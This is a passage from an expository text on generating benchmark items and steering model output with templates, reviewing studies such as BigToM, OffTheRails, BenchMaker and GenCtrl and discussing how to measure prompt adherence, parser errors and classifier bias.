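After this step the model has no further part in the work. A program picks sentences from the filled template and joins them into a story. For one kind of item it takes the context, desire, percept, belief and event, adds one of the two awareness sentences, and asks whether Mei believes that the oyster contains a pearl or is empty. If $s_0$ is the object's original state and $s_1$ its state after the event, the correct answer is

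$$b = \begin{cases} s_1 & \text{if the agent perceives the event} \\ s_0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Mei believes the oyster is empty if she notices the octopus, and otherwise still believes it contains a pearl. The two stories differ by one sentence, so any difference in a model's answers must come from that sentence.

A second kind of item ends the same way but asks what Mei will do. To answer, a model has to go through a belief that the story leaves unstated:

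$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{percept}, \text{desire}) = \sum_{\text{belief}} P(\text{action} \mid \text{belief}, \text{desire})\, P(\text{belief} \mid \text{percept})$$

The hardest items require inferring a belief from an action. The program leaves out the awareness sentence and ends the story with Mei diving down to collect the oyster. She probably wouldn't do that if she knew it was empty, so the correct answer is that she believes it contains a pearl.

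Each of these three inferences appears with an aware or an unaware agent, with the initial belief stated or left out, and with the real event or the random one, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 conditions. In a 25th condition, the only question is about the agent's initial belief. GPT-4 filled 200 templates, and each gives one item per condition, for 5,000 items in total.

Because of this design, GPT-4 could write questions that it could not answer reliably. When it answered the backward items without examples, it got both the aware and the unaware version right for only 40% of stories. People scored 82% on the aware version and 72% on the unaware one. Filling the slots takes only short forward steps, such as working out what a diver would do if she thought an oyster was empty. The program creates the harder link, between an action and a hidden belief, by choosing which sentences to show.

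### How well the structure held

GPT-4 departed from the layout in about 2–3% of outputs. Gandhi and colleagues used a parser to check each output for the slots and discarded those that failed. At that rate, getting 200 usable templates takes about 205 outputs.

Two experts, both among the paper's authors, rated 100 templates in all 25 conditions. One judged that the story followed its assigned structure in 91.9% of them, and the other in 96.0%. They agreed on 94%, which implies that about nine templates were faulted by at least one expert and about three by both. Both gave an average rating of about 4.3 out of 5 for whether the story tested the intended behaviour.

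The appendix also reports common-sense errors, in which the agent's awareness of the change was wrong, in 1–2% of cases. The main text reports them in about 3% of the tests, and Gandhi and colleagues do not explain the difference.

These figures describe different faults in different sets of text. The 2–3% is the share of raw outputs that the parser rejected for bad format or unfilled slots, and none of those outputs reached the benchmark. The experts checked meaning, probably in templates that had already passed the parser, so the 4% and 8% they faulted would be in addition to the parser's rejections. The awareness errors concern only the relation between the event and what the agent perceives.

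The share of templates with an error also differs from the share of items with one, because some template sentences appear in more items than others. Of a template's 25 items, a wrong context sentence appears in all 25, a wrong event sentence in 12, and a wrong "does not notice" sentence about the main event in 4.

Two of the five extra examples that Gandhi and colleagues print have faults in these relations, although each sentence is acceptable by itself. In one, Naveen, a baker, sees that his oven is hot, listens to a street musician and starts baking. The question is whether he believes the oven is still hot or has cooled because of the power outage, but the story has no power outage because the program had replaced it with the musician. In the other, a neighbour replaces a teacher's parcel with one that holds a scarf, and the teacher then retrieves "the original package with the book".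 According to the answer key, she believes the package contains a scarf, although "the package" could just as well mean the one she retrieved.

In ratings by 200 people, BigToM's stories still scored 1.15 points higher than crowd-written ones and 0.26 points higher than test stories written by researchers, averaged over clarity, coherence and lack of ambiguity. But the raters saw only items that ask about a belief directly, which are the simplest to assemble, while both faulty examples are backward items. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) relies on scores from a corrected version of BigToM because an earlier study had found errors in the original.

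OpenAI's older models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo, followed the instructions less well and often made common-sense errors. Gandhi and colleagues split the work into stages, writing the context first, then the initial beliefs and desires, then the event. They also added verifiers, which are model calls that criticize a filled template, and revisers, which rewrite it. Each addition helped, but too many mistakes remained, and switching to GPT-4 with a single stage solved most of the problem. They give no error rates for the older models, so the size of the gap is unknown.

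### OffTheRails and the relation GPT-4 got wrong

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, applied the method to moral dilemmas. Their benchmark, OffTheRails, has 50 scenarios in eight versions each, or 400 items. The versions combine three variables:

- The harm is either a means to a good outcome or a side effect of pursuing it.
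- The harm is either evitable or would happen whatever the agent does.
- The agent either acts or fails to stop someone else from acting.

Means and side effect can involve the same three events, the action $A$, the harm $H$ and the good outcome $G$. They differ in which event causes which:

$$\text{means: } A \to H \to G \qquad\qquad \text{side effect: } H \leftarrow A \to G$$

Philosophers illustrate this with a runaway trolley that is about to kill several workers. Pushing a man into its path uses his death as a means, because his body is what stops the trolley. Turning the trolley onto a side track where one man is standing makes his death a side effect, because the workers would survive even if the side track were empty.

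GPT-4 did not reliably keep the means and side-effect versions of a scenario distinct when it wrote both in one output, so Fränken and colleagues split the generation into two stages. In the first, GPT-4 writes each version in response to a separate request. Each version includes the agent's opportunity, the harm, the good outcome, another cause of the harm that the agent could prevent, and an outside cause that nobody could prevent. People supervise only this stage. The second stage turns each version into four variants, which differ in whether the harm is evitable and whether the agent acts. The paper does not report how often GPT-4 confused the two versions before or after the split.

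One published item suggests that the problem did not go away entirely. In the story, Noor, an architect, can renovate a city park. "As a means to" better facilities, the renovation requires closing a beloved space for a time, which disappoints the residents. Closing the park may be necessary for the work, but the residents' disappointment does nothing to improve the facilities. The wording presents the harm as a means, but it looks more like a side effect.

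Fränken and colleagues did check another variable, the strength of the harm and the good. To pair mild harms with mild goods and severe harms with very good outcomes, they added few-shot examples sorted into "mild harm" and "severe harm". Eighty people rated sentences from 10 of the 50 scenarios on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). The researchers reversed the scale for half of the design to guard against a habit of choosing one end. Severe harms scored 1.42 points worse than mild ones (95% credible interval 1.32 to 1.53), and very good outcomes scored 0.69 points better than mildly good ones (0.59 to 0.81).

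The examples moved the harm to the intended level. But the raters judged only how bad or good a single event was, and they weren't asked whether the harm caused the good.

A second experiment gives indirect evidence on that. One hundred people judged the mild scenarios. They rated harm as a means 0.09 points less permissible than harm as a side effect, and evitable harm 0.24 points less permissible than inevitable harm. Fränken and colleagues call their effects rather weak and suggest that the stories leave too much open, since a reader may assume that someone else would renovate the park if Noor did not. Loose causal links like the one in Noor's story could also weaken the effect.

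Two later projects use templates or a program, rather than a model, to set the relations in a story. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also varies means and side effect, but it builds the text from structured templates and uses GPT-4.1 mini only to make the wording more natural. A file records the value of every variable. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) does the same for theory of mind, with a program that generates the story and a model that may paraphrase it. The stories are probably less varied as a result, and the relations hold only if the rewriting doesn't change them.

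### Items that parse but do not work

A program cannot always write the relation, especially when it rests on common sense. In *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, Roemmele and Gordon (2024) measured how often models get such a relation right. They had 11 open models write items for COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect. Each item has a premise, such as "The girl received a trophy", a question about its cause or result, and two possible answers, one more plausible than the other. Each model received 1,000 prompts, each with a different set of three examples and no instruction.

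A parser accepted between 976 and 993 of each model's 1,000 outputs. It also rejected items with two identical slots and items that copied an existing COPA item. Roemmele and Gordon then drew 300 accepted items per model. They counted an item as valid if an expert and two outside raters all chose the answer that the model had marked as more plausible. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Outputs that parsed | Valid items | Model's own accuracy on COPA |
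|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7B | 98.3% | 10.0% | 53.2% |
| BLOOM-176B | 98.0% | 22.7% | 57.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.3% | 31.0% | 93.8% |
| Phi-2 | 98.7% | 44.0% | 90.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.8% | 46.3% | 97.6% |

Even the weakest model's outputs parsed almost perfectly, while validity rose with accuracy on COPA questions (rank correlation 0.87 across all 11 models).

The sentences in the invalid items were usually reasonable, but they were related to each other in the wrong way. In one item, a man stubs his toe, and the two possible results are that he flinched and that he winced. In another, someone eats mouldy bread, and the possible results are that they vomit or get an unusual stomachache. In a third, a woman is fired for showing up late, and the more plausible cause is that she arrived late for work.

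One of COPA's original writers judged that only 45% to 66% of the valid items, depending on the model, were good enough to add to the benchmark. For Llama 2 70B, that is fewer than three in ten of its parsed items. The models date from 2022 and 2023, and a prompt explaining what makes a good item might have raised these figures.

### Newer models

Format errors have become rare. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) had models add annotations to program code so that a verifier, a tool that proves code correct, could check it. GPT-4 made syntax errors in 27% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 1%.

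Models still have trouble with the relations between slots. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) uses a sentence template with five slots: agent, verb, patient (the thing acted on), instrument and location. The model fixes every slot except the agent, then writes four agents that make the event clearly plausible, somewhat plausible, somewhat implausible and clearly implausible. For catching a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field, the agents are a goalie, a referee, a hockey player and a ballerina.

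In one pass, GPT-5.1 got all four agents right for 51.7% of 60 verbs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 43.3%. Only 28.3% of each model's sets also passed the checks on the scene and on whether the agents would look different in a picture. Baghel and colleagues then had an evaluator point out specific faults over up to three rounds of revision. The share of sets with four correct agents rose to 86.7% for GPT-5.1 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6.

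Part of this gain may only reflect closer agreement with GPT-5.1, which both directed the revisions and scored the results. When Qwen3-30B scored the same sets, there was little improvement. The share of GPT-5.1's sets that passed every check fell from 51.7% before revision to 41.7% after it, while Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 51.7% to 56.4%. Qwen is the weaker judge, though, because GPT-5.1 matched eight human raters about as well as they matched each other, and Qwen matched them less closely. Revision probably helps, but by less than GPT-5.1's scores suggest.

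Baghel and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning and had them reason in a scratchpad in the output, so the same models might do better with built-in reasoning on. People also found the levels hard to tell apart. The raters disagreed most about the somewhat implausible agents, and the best evaluator classified only 57% of these correctly.

Success depended heavily on the verb. Across all models and methods, 42.4% of the sets for "throw" passed every check, but only 3.4% of those for "tickle" or "pay". No occupation is associated with tickling, so no agent is the obvious choice for the most plausible level. When a template fixes some slots and varies another, the fixed slots should therefore be compatible with every value of the varied one.

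*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) shows where output from a longer template fails. GPT-5.5 writes two conversations about a source document, and in one of them the assistant makes a single planned mistake in one turn. The model first writes a blueprint that outlines every turn, then the conversations, and it also checks the results. Of 1,200 blueprints, 1,194 were coherent. The conversations followed the blueprint in 1,031 of these, and in 821 of those the source supported every claim except the planned mistake. Some of this decline comes from length, since one unsupported claim anywhere in the two conversations is enough to disqualify the pair.

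### Faults that remain after checking

Most test items go through some automatic check before anyone uses them, so the error rate after checking is the one that matters to users. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchMaker, in which GPT-4o mini writes multiple-choice questions and checks each part as it goes. It then answers its own question several times. If the most common answer differs from the marked one, it compares the reasoning behind the two and chooses between them. After these checks, the researchers read 80 random questions and found three with the wrong answer marked and three with no correct option. In all six, the question, the options and the marked answer did not match each other.

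Three other projects report similar audits. *MeditronFO* (2026) had a clinician read synthetic medical items. For *MIRROR* (2026), which tests how well models judge their own abilities, one author re-labelled items without seeing the automatic labels. *FormalRx* (2026) covers mistakes in translating mathematics into a formal language, and its researchers checked whether artificial mistakes were labelled with the correct one of 28 types.

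| Work | Items read | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 80 | 7.5% faulty |
| *MeditronFO* | 60 | 10% with factual errors, 6.7% with hallucinations (invented content) |
| Tang, Liu and colleagues | 120 | 14% ambiguous or wrongly labelled |
| *FormalRx* | 200 | 2% wrongly labelled |
| *MIRROR* | 420 | 10% in dispute, 0.2% wrongly labelled |

These rates are not comparable, because each audit defines a fault differently. In *MIRROR*, the author disagreed with the automatic label on 42 items but counted only one as a real labelling error. In *FormalRx*, a model checked and corrected the labels, so 98% correct labels does not mean that the generator made the requested mistake 98% of the time. The samples are also small. BenchMaker had 6 faults in 80 questions, so its true fault rate could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 15%.

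Language models are poor substitutes for human readers in these audits. BenchMaker's automatic judge flagged five questions, including only three of the six that people had found. Each of the two models that judged *MeditronFO*'s items caught three of the six factual errors the clinician had found and one of the four hallucinations.

Yuan and colleagues argue that a few faulty questions do little damage when the aim is to rank models. If a share $K$ of questions is faulty, and two models with true accuracies $a$ and $b$ do equally well on the faulty ones, then the measured difference between them is

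$$\bar a - \bar b = (1 - K)(a - b)$$

The better model stays ahead, but the gap shrinks. With $K = 0.075$, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 9.25, and detecting it takes about 17% more questions. This assumes the two models do equally well on faulty questions, which is doubtful when the marked answer is wrong, because a stronger model is more likely to give the right answer and lose the point.

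An item can also meet its specification and still be bad. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that wrong labels in existing benchmarks come most often from the way their makers constructed or checked the items. Some answers count as correct because they satisfy the construction rule, even though the other answer is better. Noor's "as a means to" has the same weakness.

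Difficulty is an especially clear case of a slot that the model fills without effect. Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for questions at levels from 1 to 10 and compared the requested level with how many models got each question wrong. For general-knowledge questions, the rank correlation was 0.021, which is practically zero. Asking the model to rate the finished questions raised it only to 0.089. What worked better was to have the model answer each question $T$ times and count how often its answer $\bar a_i^{\,j}$ differed from the marked answer $a_i$:

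$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\bar a_i^{\,j} \neq a_i\right]$$

The difficulty score in the prompt had a correlation of 0.415 with actual difficulty, so a writer who needs hard questions should generate many and measure their difficulty rather than rely on the score.

### Working out relations in code

The company can apply the same division of labour to a harder kind of email. Suppose, continuing the invented case, that it wants to test whether its software decides refund requests correctly, and that customers have 30 days to ask for a refund. If the model wrote the dates, the decision and the email, it might describe a lamp bought seven weeks ago and mark the refund as due. A program can choose the dates and work out the decision, leaving only the prose to the model:

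```
Product: desk lamp              (program picks)
Problem: the base is cracked    (program picks)
Bought: 3 March                 (program picks)
Email sent: 20 April            (program picks)
Refund due: no                  (program works out)
Email:                          (model writes)
```

The model still has to include the correct purchase date in the email, and a program can search the text for it. The prompt should leave out the "Refund due" line, because a customer would not know the decision and the model might mention it in the complaint.

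## Measuring how closely output follows the prompt

The company now has a prompt for its helpdesk emails and needs to know how many of the emails meet the requirements. A program can check whether an email is a single line, whether it begins with an unwanted label, how many words it has and whether it contains the word "lamp". Checking the tone takes a person or a classifier, which is a model trained to sort texts into categories. Checking that the customer complains only about the cracked base is harder still, since a search for "cracked" would also accept an email about a cracked bulb.

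Whatever does the checking, let $c(y)$ be 1 if the output $y$ meets a requirement and 0 if it does not. The measured adherence over $n$ outputs is then

$$\hat a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(y_i)$$

If 190 of 200 emails pass, adherence is 95%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%. A second prompt that scores 92% on another 200 emails may be just as good.

### Several requirements at once

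Most prompts set several requirements, and averaging the scores for each requirement hides how few outputs meet all of them. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) reran 12 systems on shared sets of prompts and scored them all the same way. Two were chat models from 2023, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat, which were only given a prompt. Most of the others were built on GPT-2 or models of similar age, with extra training or a mechanism that changes token probabilities during generation. In one task, each text had to have a given sentiment (positive or negative) and cover one of four topics.

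| System | Right sentiment | Right topic | Average | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG (extra training) | 85.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 53.9% |
| PPLM (changes token probabilities) | 59.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2, no examples | 87.6% | 55.7% | 71.6% | 48.4% |
| Falcon, no examples | 67.9% | 40.7% | 54.3% | 29.3% |
| Multi CTG (extra training) | 50.1% | 24.9% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The last column is close to the product of the first two, so errors in sentiment and topic were roughly independent. If the same holds for a template with four requirements, each met 95% of the time, only about 81% of outputs will meet all four ($0.95^4$). Multi CTG got the sentiment right half the time, the topic a quarter of the time and both an eighth of the time, which is what a system that ignored the request would score. Its 37.5% average is therefore not evidence of partial control.

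Keyword scores depend on whether a text must contain at least one of the required words or all of them. When Llama 2 had to use four given words, such as "router", "Linux", "keyboard" and "server", 89.8% of its texts contained at least one but only 27.6% contained all four.

### The parser that hid correct answers

Even a simple scoring program can measure the wrong thing. In Dwivedi and Soni's study of example counts, their first parser could not find a label in most of Llama 3.3 70B's replies and counted those replies as wrong. They wrote a second parser and scored the model again.

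| Examples in prompt | Replies the first parser could not read | F1, first parser | F1, second parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

With five examples, the corrected score is about three times the score from the first parser (206% higher). The first parser also made the model appear to do worst with five examples, when it actually did worst with two. Anyone relying on that parser would have concluded that giving the model five examples severely hurt its performance.

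Dwivedi and Soni's explanation for the error is doubtful. They say the first parser missed the label because the model buried it in a sentence, and they quote a reply ending in "World" with asterisks around it. But the code they print searches for each label anywhere in the reply and ignores capitals, so it would have found "World". The quoted reply is also longer than their 20-token limit on answers. The printed code would miss "Science & Technology", because the official label has a slash, but only about a quarter of the news items belonged to that category. The parser that produced these numbers was probably stricter than the printed one.

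The instruction was to reply with only the category name, so a full sentence breaks the required format even if it contains the right label. Template writers need scores from both a strict parser, which measures format, and a lenient one, which measures the answer. The lenient parser takes the first label it finds, so it would misread "not World news but Business" as World. Dwivedi and Soni recommend reporting the share of unreadable replies next to the score and keeping a sample of raw outputs. Reading even twenty rejected replies would probably have exposed the fault.

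### Errors in classifiers

A classifier's mistakes shift the measured adherence in a way that one can calculate. Suppose that a share $a$ of the outputs really have the wanted property, and the classifier recognizes a share $s$ of those and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the rest. The share $q$ that it reports is

$$q = a\,s + (1-a)\,f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose the company's classifier recognizes 90% of angry emails and mistakes 5% of polite ones for angry. If it labels 83% of the emails meant to be angry as angry, the true figure is about 92%. The company can estimate these two rates, $s$ and $f$, by labelling a hundred or so of its own emails by hand, since rates measured on another kind of text may not apply.

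Published classifiers differ enough to change how systems rank. Lorandi and Belz tested three sentiment classifiers on Yelp reviews, and one of them recognized only 73% of the reviews in one class, presumably the positive ones. If so, a system that wrote perfect positive reviews would score 73% with it. GeDi, a system that steers GPT-2 with a second model, scored 95.0%, 97.6% and 81.0% with the three classifiers. It ranked third when Lorandi and Belz averaged the three scores, and first when they used the classifiers' majority vote on each text.

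Lorandi and Belz could also compare eight of their scores with those in the systems' original papers. The correlation was only 0.31, and five of the eight were lower in the new test. The largest gap was for DExperts, which combines the predictions of a model trained on wanted text and one trained on unwanted text. Its sentiment score fell from 95.4% to 50.5%. Lorandi and Belz take such gaps as evidence that published results can misrepresent what systems can do. The DExperts gap could also have come from an error in the rerun. If the requested sentiment was not passed to the system, it would score about 50%, because there were only two sentiments to choose from.

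Checks that look mechanical also make errors. One keyword system put all four exact words into every text, yet a check that first reduced words to their dictionary forms scored it at 98.9% instead of 100%. Lorandi and Belz attribute the error to the program that did the reducing.

### Style and structure in an older benchmark

Human ratings avoid some of these faults but have others. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024), three paid readers scored each text from 1 to 10 for a requested quality. In most tasks, the model, Mistral 7B Instruct (2023), continued a text from its opening. Each task had 50 openings, except world news, which had 20. The first author also wrote continuations as a human baseline.

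| Requested quality | No request | Request, no examples | Request, two examples | Human writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 6.48 | 7.86 | 7.72 | 7.92 |
| Positive | 7.26 | 8.11 | 7.69 | 8.04 |
| About world news | 6.79 | 7.89 | 7.72 | 7.84 |
| Sensational | 7.08 | 7.20 | 7.04 | 7.24 |
| Exciting | 6.76 | 7.53 | 7.55 | 7.44 |
| Ironic | 6.92 | 7.65 | 7.18 | 7.91 |

In the first two rows, the text without a request comes from the base version of the model. Ashok and Póczos conclude that prompting matches human performance on most of these tasks. The scores are close, but the scale leaves little room for a difference. For sensationalism, readers gave 7.08 to text written without a request to be sensational and 7.24 to text by a person who was trying to be. The human baseline also comes from only one person.

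Prompts with two examples did worse than prompts with none in five of the six rows, but the irony result is unreliable. With examples in the prompt, the model often finished its story and then wrote another prompt and story, and Ashok and Póczos did not remove this extra text before the readers scored the output. Their printed few-shot prompt for irony also omits the word "ironic", ending the instruction at "Make the output". If the model received that prompt, it had to infer from two stories that the output should be ironic.

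They used a program to check whether outputs met structural requirements. The prompts used five sets of openings and included no examples. The table shows the lowest and highest share of compliant outputs among the five sets.

| Requirement | Outputs that complied |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 sentence | 88–100% |
| Exactly 3 sentences | 80–88% |
| 1 to 5 words | 50–72% |
| Exactly 5 words | 0–34% |
| Exactly 10 words | 8–15% |
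| Exactly 1 noun | 0% |
| Exactly 2 verbs | 0% |
| No pronouns | 100% |

The model was much better at counting sentences than words, which is plausible because a model writes in tokens. The last three rows are harder to believe. Ashok and Póczos tested two other methods on the same requirements, and both also scored 0% on nouns and verbs in all five sets. On pronouns, every method scored 100% on every set, except for a single 94%, even though one set consisted of short stories, which rarely go on for long without "he", "she" or "it". A counter that returned zero for almost every text would produce this pattern, because it would fail every text that needed one noun and pass every text that needed no pronouns. Ashok and Póczos present the zeros as a catastrophic failure of control, but they don't report testing the counter. The low scores for exact word counts are better evidence that the model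 had trouble controlling structure.

The prompts were also worded clumsily. They specified a number "between" two limits, so a request for exactly two verbs became one for between 2 and 2 verbs. A clearer prompt might have improved the results.

### Whether examples improve control

Lorandi and Belz also tested their two chat models with and without two examples in the prompt. The table gives the number of texts that contained all four keywords.

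| Task | Falcon, none | Falcon, two | Llama 2, none | Llama 2, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 79.8% | 65.8% | 90.7% | 82.1% |
| Topic | 45.9% | 39.0% | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| All four keywords | 28.8% | 27.0% | 27.6% | 17.7% |
| Sentiment and topic | 29.3% | 24.6% | 48.4% | 39.3% |

Adding examples to the prompt lowered every score. Part of the drop may again come from extra text, because Lorandi and Belz removed only the prompt from Llama 2's output and kept whatever followed. On keywords, Llama 2's few-shot score fell sharply on only two of the four sets of prompts, which looks more like a formatting problem than a general inability to use examples.

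In Lorandi and Belz's study, specialized systems did better than the chat models. Prior CTG reached 84.3% on topic, against 55.6% for the best chat result, whereas Ashok and Póczos had found that prompting beat the specialized methods. The two studies tested mostly different methods and, more importantly, used different judges. Lorandi and Belz's topic classifiers were all trained on AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories. Such a classifier may not label a chat model's friendly paragraph about running a shop as business news, even if a person would accept it. One of the three classifiers for each task also came from the paper that introduced Prior CTG. These scores therefore don't show that people would rank the systems the same way.

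Other work found that examples help. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested control at three levels of detail. For the trait of autonomy, the model must express autonomy in general at the first level, express it as self-directed choice at the second, and use the word "self-authored" at the third. The benchmark covers personality, sentiment and language features, with eight targets per level in each area and 30 test questions per target. GPT-4.1 mini scored how well each answer expressed its target, from 0 to 4. The table shows the scores averaged over the three areas.

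| Model | Examples | Level 1 (general) | Level 2 (manner) | Level 3 (exact wording) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 2.66 | 3.00 | 2.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 2.67 | 2.96 | 2.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 2.46 | 2.54 | 2.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 | 2.75 | 3.14 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 2.60 | 2.95 | 2.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 3.03 | 3.35 | 2.91 |

Three examples made no real difference to Gemma but helped the other two models at every level. The form of the examples may explain why they worked better here than in Lorandi and Belz's test. Xu and colleagues took them from pairs of answers to the same question, one with the target feature and one without it, worded as similarly as possible. Such a pair isolates that feature. The company could do the same by showing a polite and an angry version of the same complaint about a kettle.

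Xu and colleagues tested up to 16 examples. At the first two levels, a few examples gave most of the gain. At the third, adding more often did not help and sometimes made the results worse.

Prompting worked about equally well at all three levels, unlike methods that change a model's internal activity. One of these, DiffMean, averaged 3.0 on Gemma at the first level and 0.1 at the third. Prompting is clearly the better of the two for a template that needs exact words in exact places. The third-level scores are vaguer than they need to be, because a program can check whether "self-authored" appears in an answer. The share of answers that contain it would be more informative for a writer than an average of 2.8 from a model acting as judge.

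### Reachable and controllable values

Adherence can be high even if one value in the range never works, or if the prompt works for kettles but fails for lamps. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple, addresses this with control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through its inputs. It treats a conversation with a model as the system. The conversation starts with a prompt $x_0$, the user sends inputs $u$ (requests and feedback), and a scorer turns each output into a measurement $y$, such as a formality score from 0 to 1.

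The reachable set $\mathcal R(x_0)$ contains every value of $y$ that some input can produce from one starting prompt. The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from all of them:

$$\mathcal C = \bigcap_{x_0} \mathcal R(x_0)$$

Since nobody can test every starting prompt, Cheng and colleagues include a value in the controllable set if at least a share $1-\alpha$ of starting prompts can reach it. Coverage is the share of the desired range that lies in this set. Calibration is how closely the output matches the request, which they measure by correlation and the average size of the error.

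A system can have full coverage and almost no calibration. When Cheng and colleagues asked two image generators for pictures with a given colour saturation, the pictures covered the whole range, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation stayed below 0.1. Conversely, the small language model SmolLM3-3B was accurate on average when asked for an even or odd number, but it was not controllable because its answers depended on the starting prompt.

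### How many outputs the test needs

To estimate a reachable set, Cheng and colleagues divide the range into $N$ bins, send random requests and record which bins the outputs land in. They ignore any bin that an output hits with probability below $p$. Each output misses a given remaining bin with probability at most $1-p$, so $m$ outputs all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing at least one of the $N$ bins is then at most $N(1-p)^m$. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$ gives

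$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

With 10 bins, $p = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is $\log(0.005)/\log(0.9) \approx 50.3$, so the test needs 51 outputs per starting prompt. The bound is conservative because it makes no assumptions about the model. In a check on Gemma3-4B with $p = 0.05$, the bound gave 104 outputs, but about 40 were enough.

The number $k$ of starting prompts follows from a similar argument. A value that fewer than $1-\alpha$ of starting prompts can reach survives $k$ random ones with probability below $(1-\alpha)^k$. To keep the error from such values below $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta_C$, the test needs

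$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta_C$ at 0.05, that comes to 57 starting prompts.

The two numbers can't be combined directly, because the intersection loses any value that even one of the 57 reachable sets misses by chance. All 57 estimates therefore have to be right at once. At $\delta = 0.05$ each, the guaranteed probability of this is only $0.95^{57}$, or about 5%. Raising it to 95% requires lowering $\delta$ to about 0.0009 per starting prompt. The number of outputs needed grows only logarithmically as $\delta$ shrinks, so the test then needs 89 outputs per starting prompt, or about 5,100 in all. Allowing for $\delta_C$ as well, the overall confidence is about 90%, and reaching 95% takes somewhat more outputs. Cheng and colleagues' software searches for the combination that needs the fewest outputs.

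For the company, each pairing of a product with a problem is a starting prompt. Even with only two tones, testing 57 pairings at 74 emails each would take more than 4,200 emails, and the company wants to make only a few hundred. It would do better to measure adherence separately for each tone on a few dozen different records. The full test makes more sense for a prompt that will run many thousands of times, or for a variable with a continuous range.

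### The formality experiment

Cheng and colleagues asked SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B for a story with a randomly chosen formality between 0% and 100%. The starting prompts were conversation openings written by another model and had nothing to do with formality. After each attempt, the model received an automatic message with its score and whether the story was too formal or too informal, for up to five turns. One version of the first request had no examples, and the other had five, labelled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% formal.

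Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable after five turns, and all of them leaned toward formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached full coverage by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Five examples without feedback gave those two models wider coverage than five turns of feedback without examples, while feedback helped SmolLM3-3B more.

Qwen3-4B was also the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09, just inside the tolerance of 0.1. Examples probably account for much of this accuracy. Without them, even Qwen3-14B missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random outputs.

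In the transcripts, when asked for 25.65%, Qwen3-4B started from the example labelled 25%, "Wow I'm so tired", and wrote that it was tired of the weather, which scored 12%. After the feedback, it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. When asked for 96.31%, its second answer was "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. It then changed only the last words and returned to the same sentence by the fifth turn. The models often overshot in this way even though the feedback gave them both the target and the score.

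This suggests that examples should be spread over the whole range of a variable, with extra ones where the writer needs fine control. In a related test that left a gap in the range, Cheng and colleagues asked for sentences with an average word length between 2 and 10 letters. Four of their five examples averaged between 3 and 4 letters, and the fifth, "Stop redistribution!", was labeled 10 although its two words average 9. The models mostly failed at the longer lengths. Coverage was 61% for Gemma3-4B, 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B, which often produced stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Long average word lengths are hard to produce in any case, but the examples gave the models little guidance on them.

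The guarantees hold only for the scorer, requests and starting prompts used in each test. All the models in this section are small, and none is a leading model of 2026. Larger models will very likely score better on tone and exact counts, so a company should measure its own model rather than rely on these percentages.

### Matching a range of texts

Sometimes the examples are meant to convey a whole range of outputs, such as the mix of tones in real customer emails. Every email can then be acceptable while the set as a whole is wrong. One way to measure the difference is the total variation distance. If $q(v)$ is the wanted share of emails with value $v$ and $\hat p(v)$ is the share among the outputs, it is

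$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \left|\hat p(v) - q(v)\right|$$

The distance between the requested and actual mix of emails runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Suppose the company removes the Tone line, wants half of the emails to be angry and gets 20 angry ones out of 200. The distance is then 0.4, although a reader checking the emails one by one would find nothing wrong.

Instruction tuning probably makes this kind of matching harder, even as it makes single requests easier. In the Spectrum Tuning work described earlier, instruction tuning lowered models' ability to use information from the prompt in nearly half of the comparisons. But Ashok and Póczos got their best results on single styles by prompting instruction-tuned models. The two findings are compatible because a request for a positive text has many right answers, and a model can meet it by giving the same one every time.

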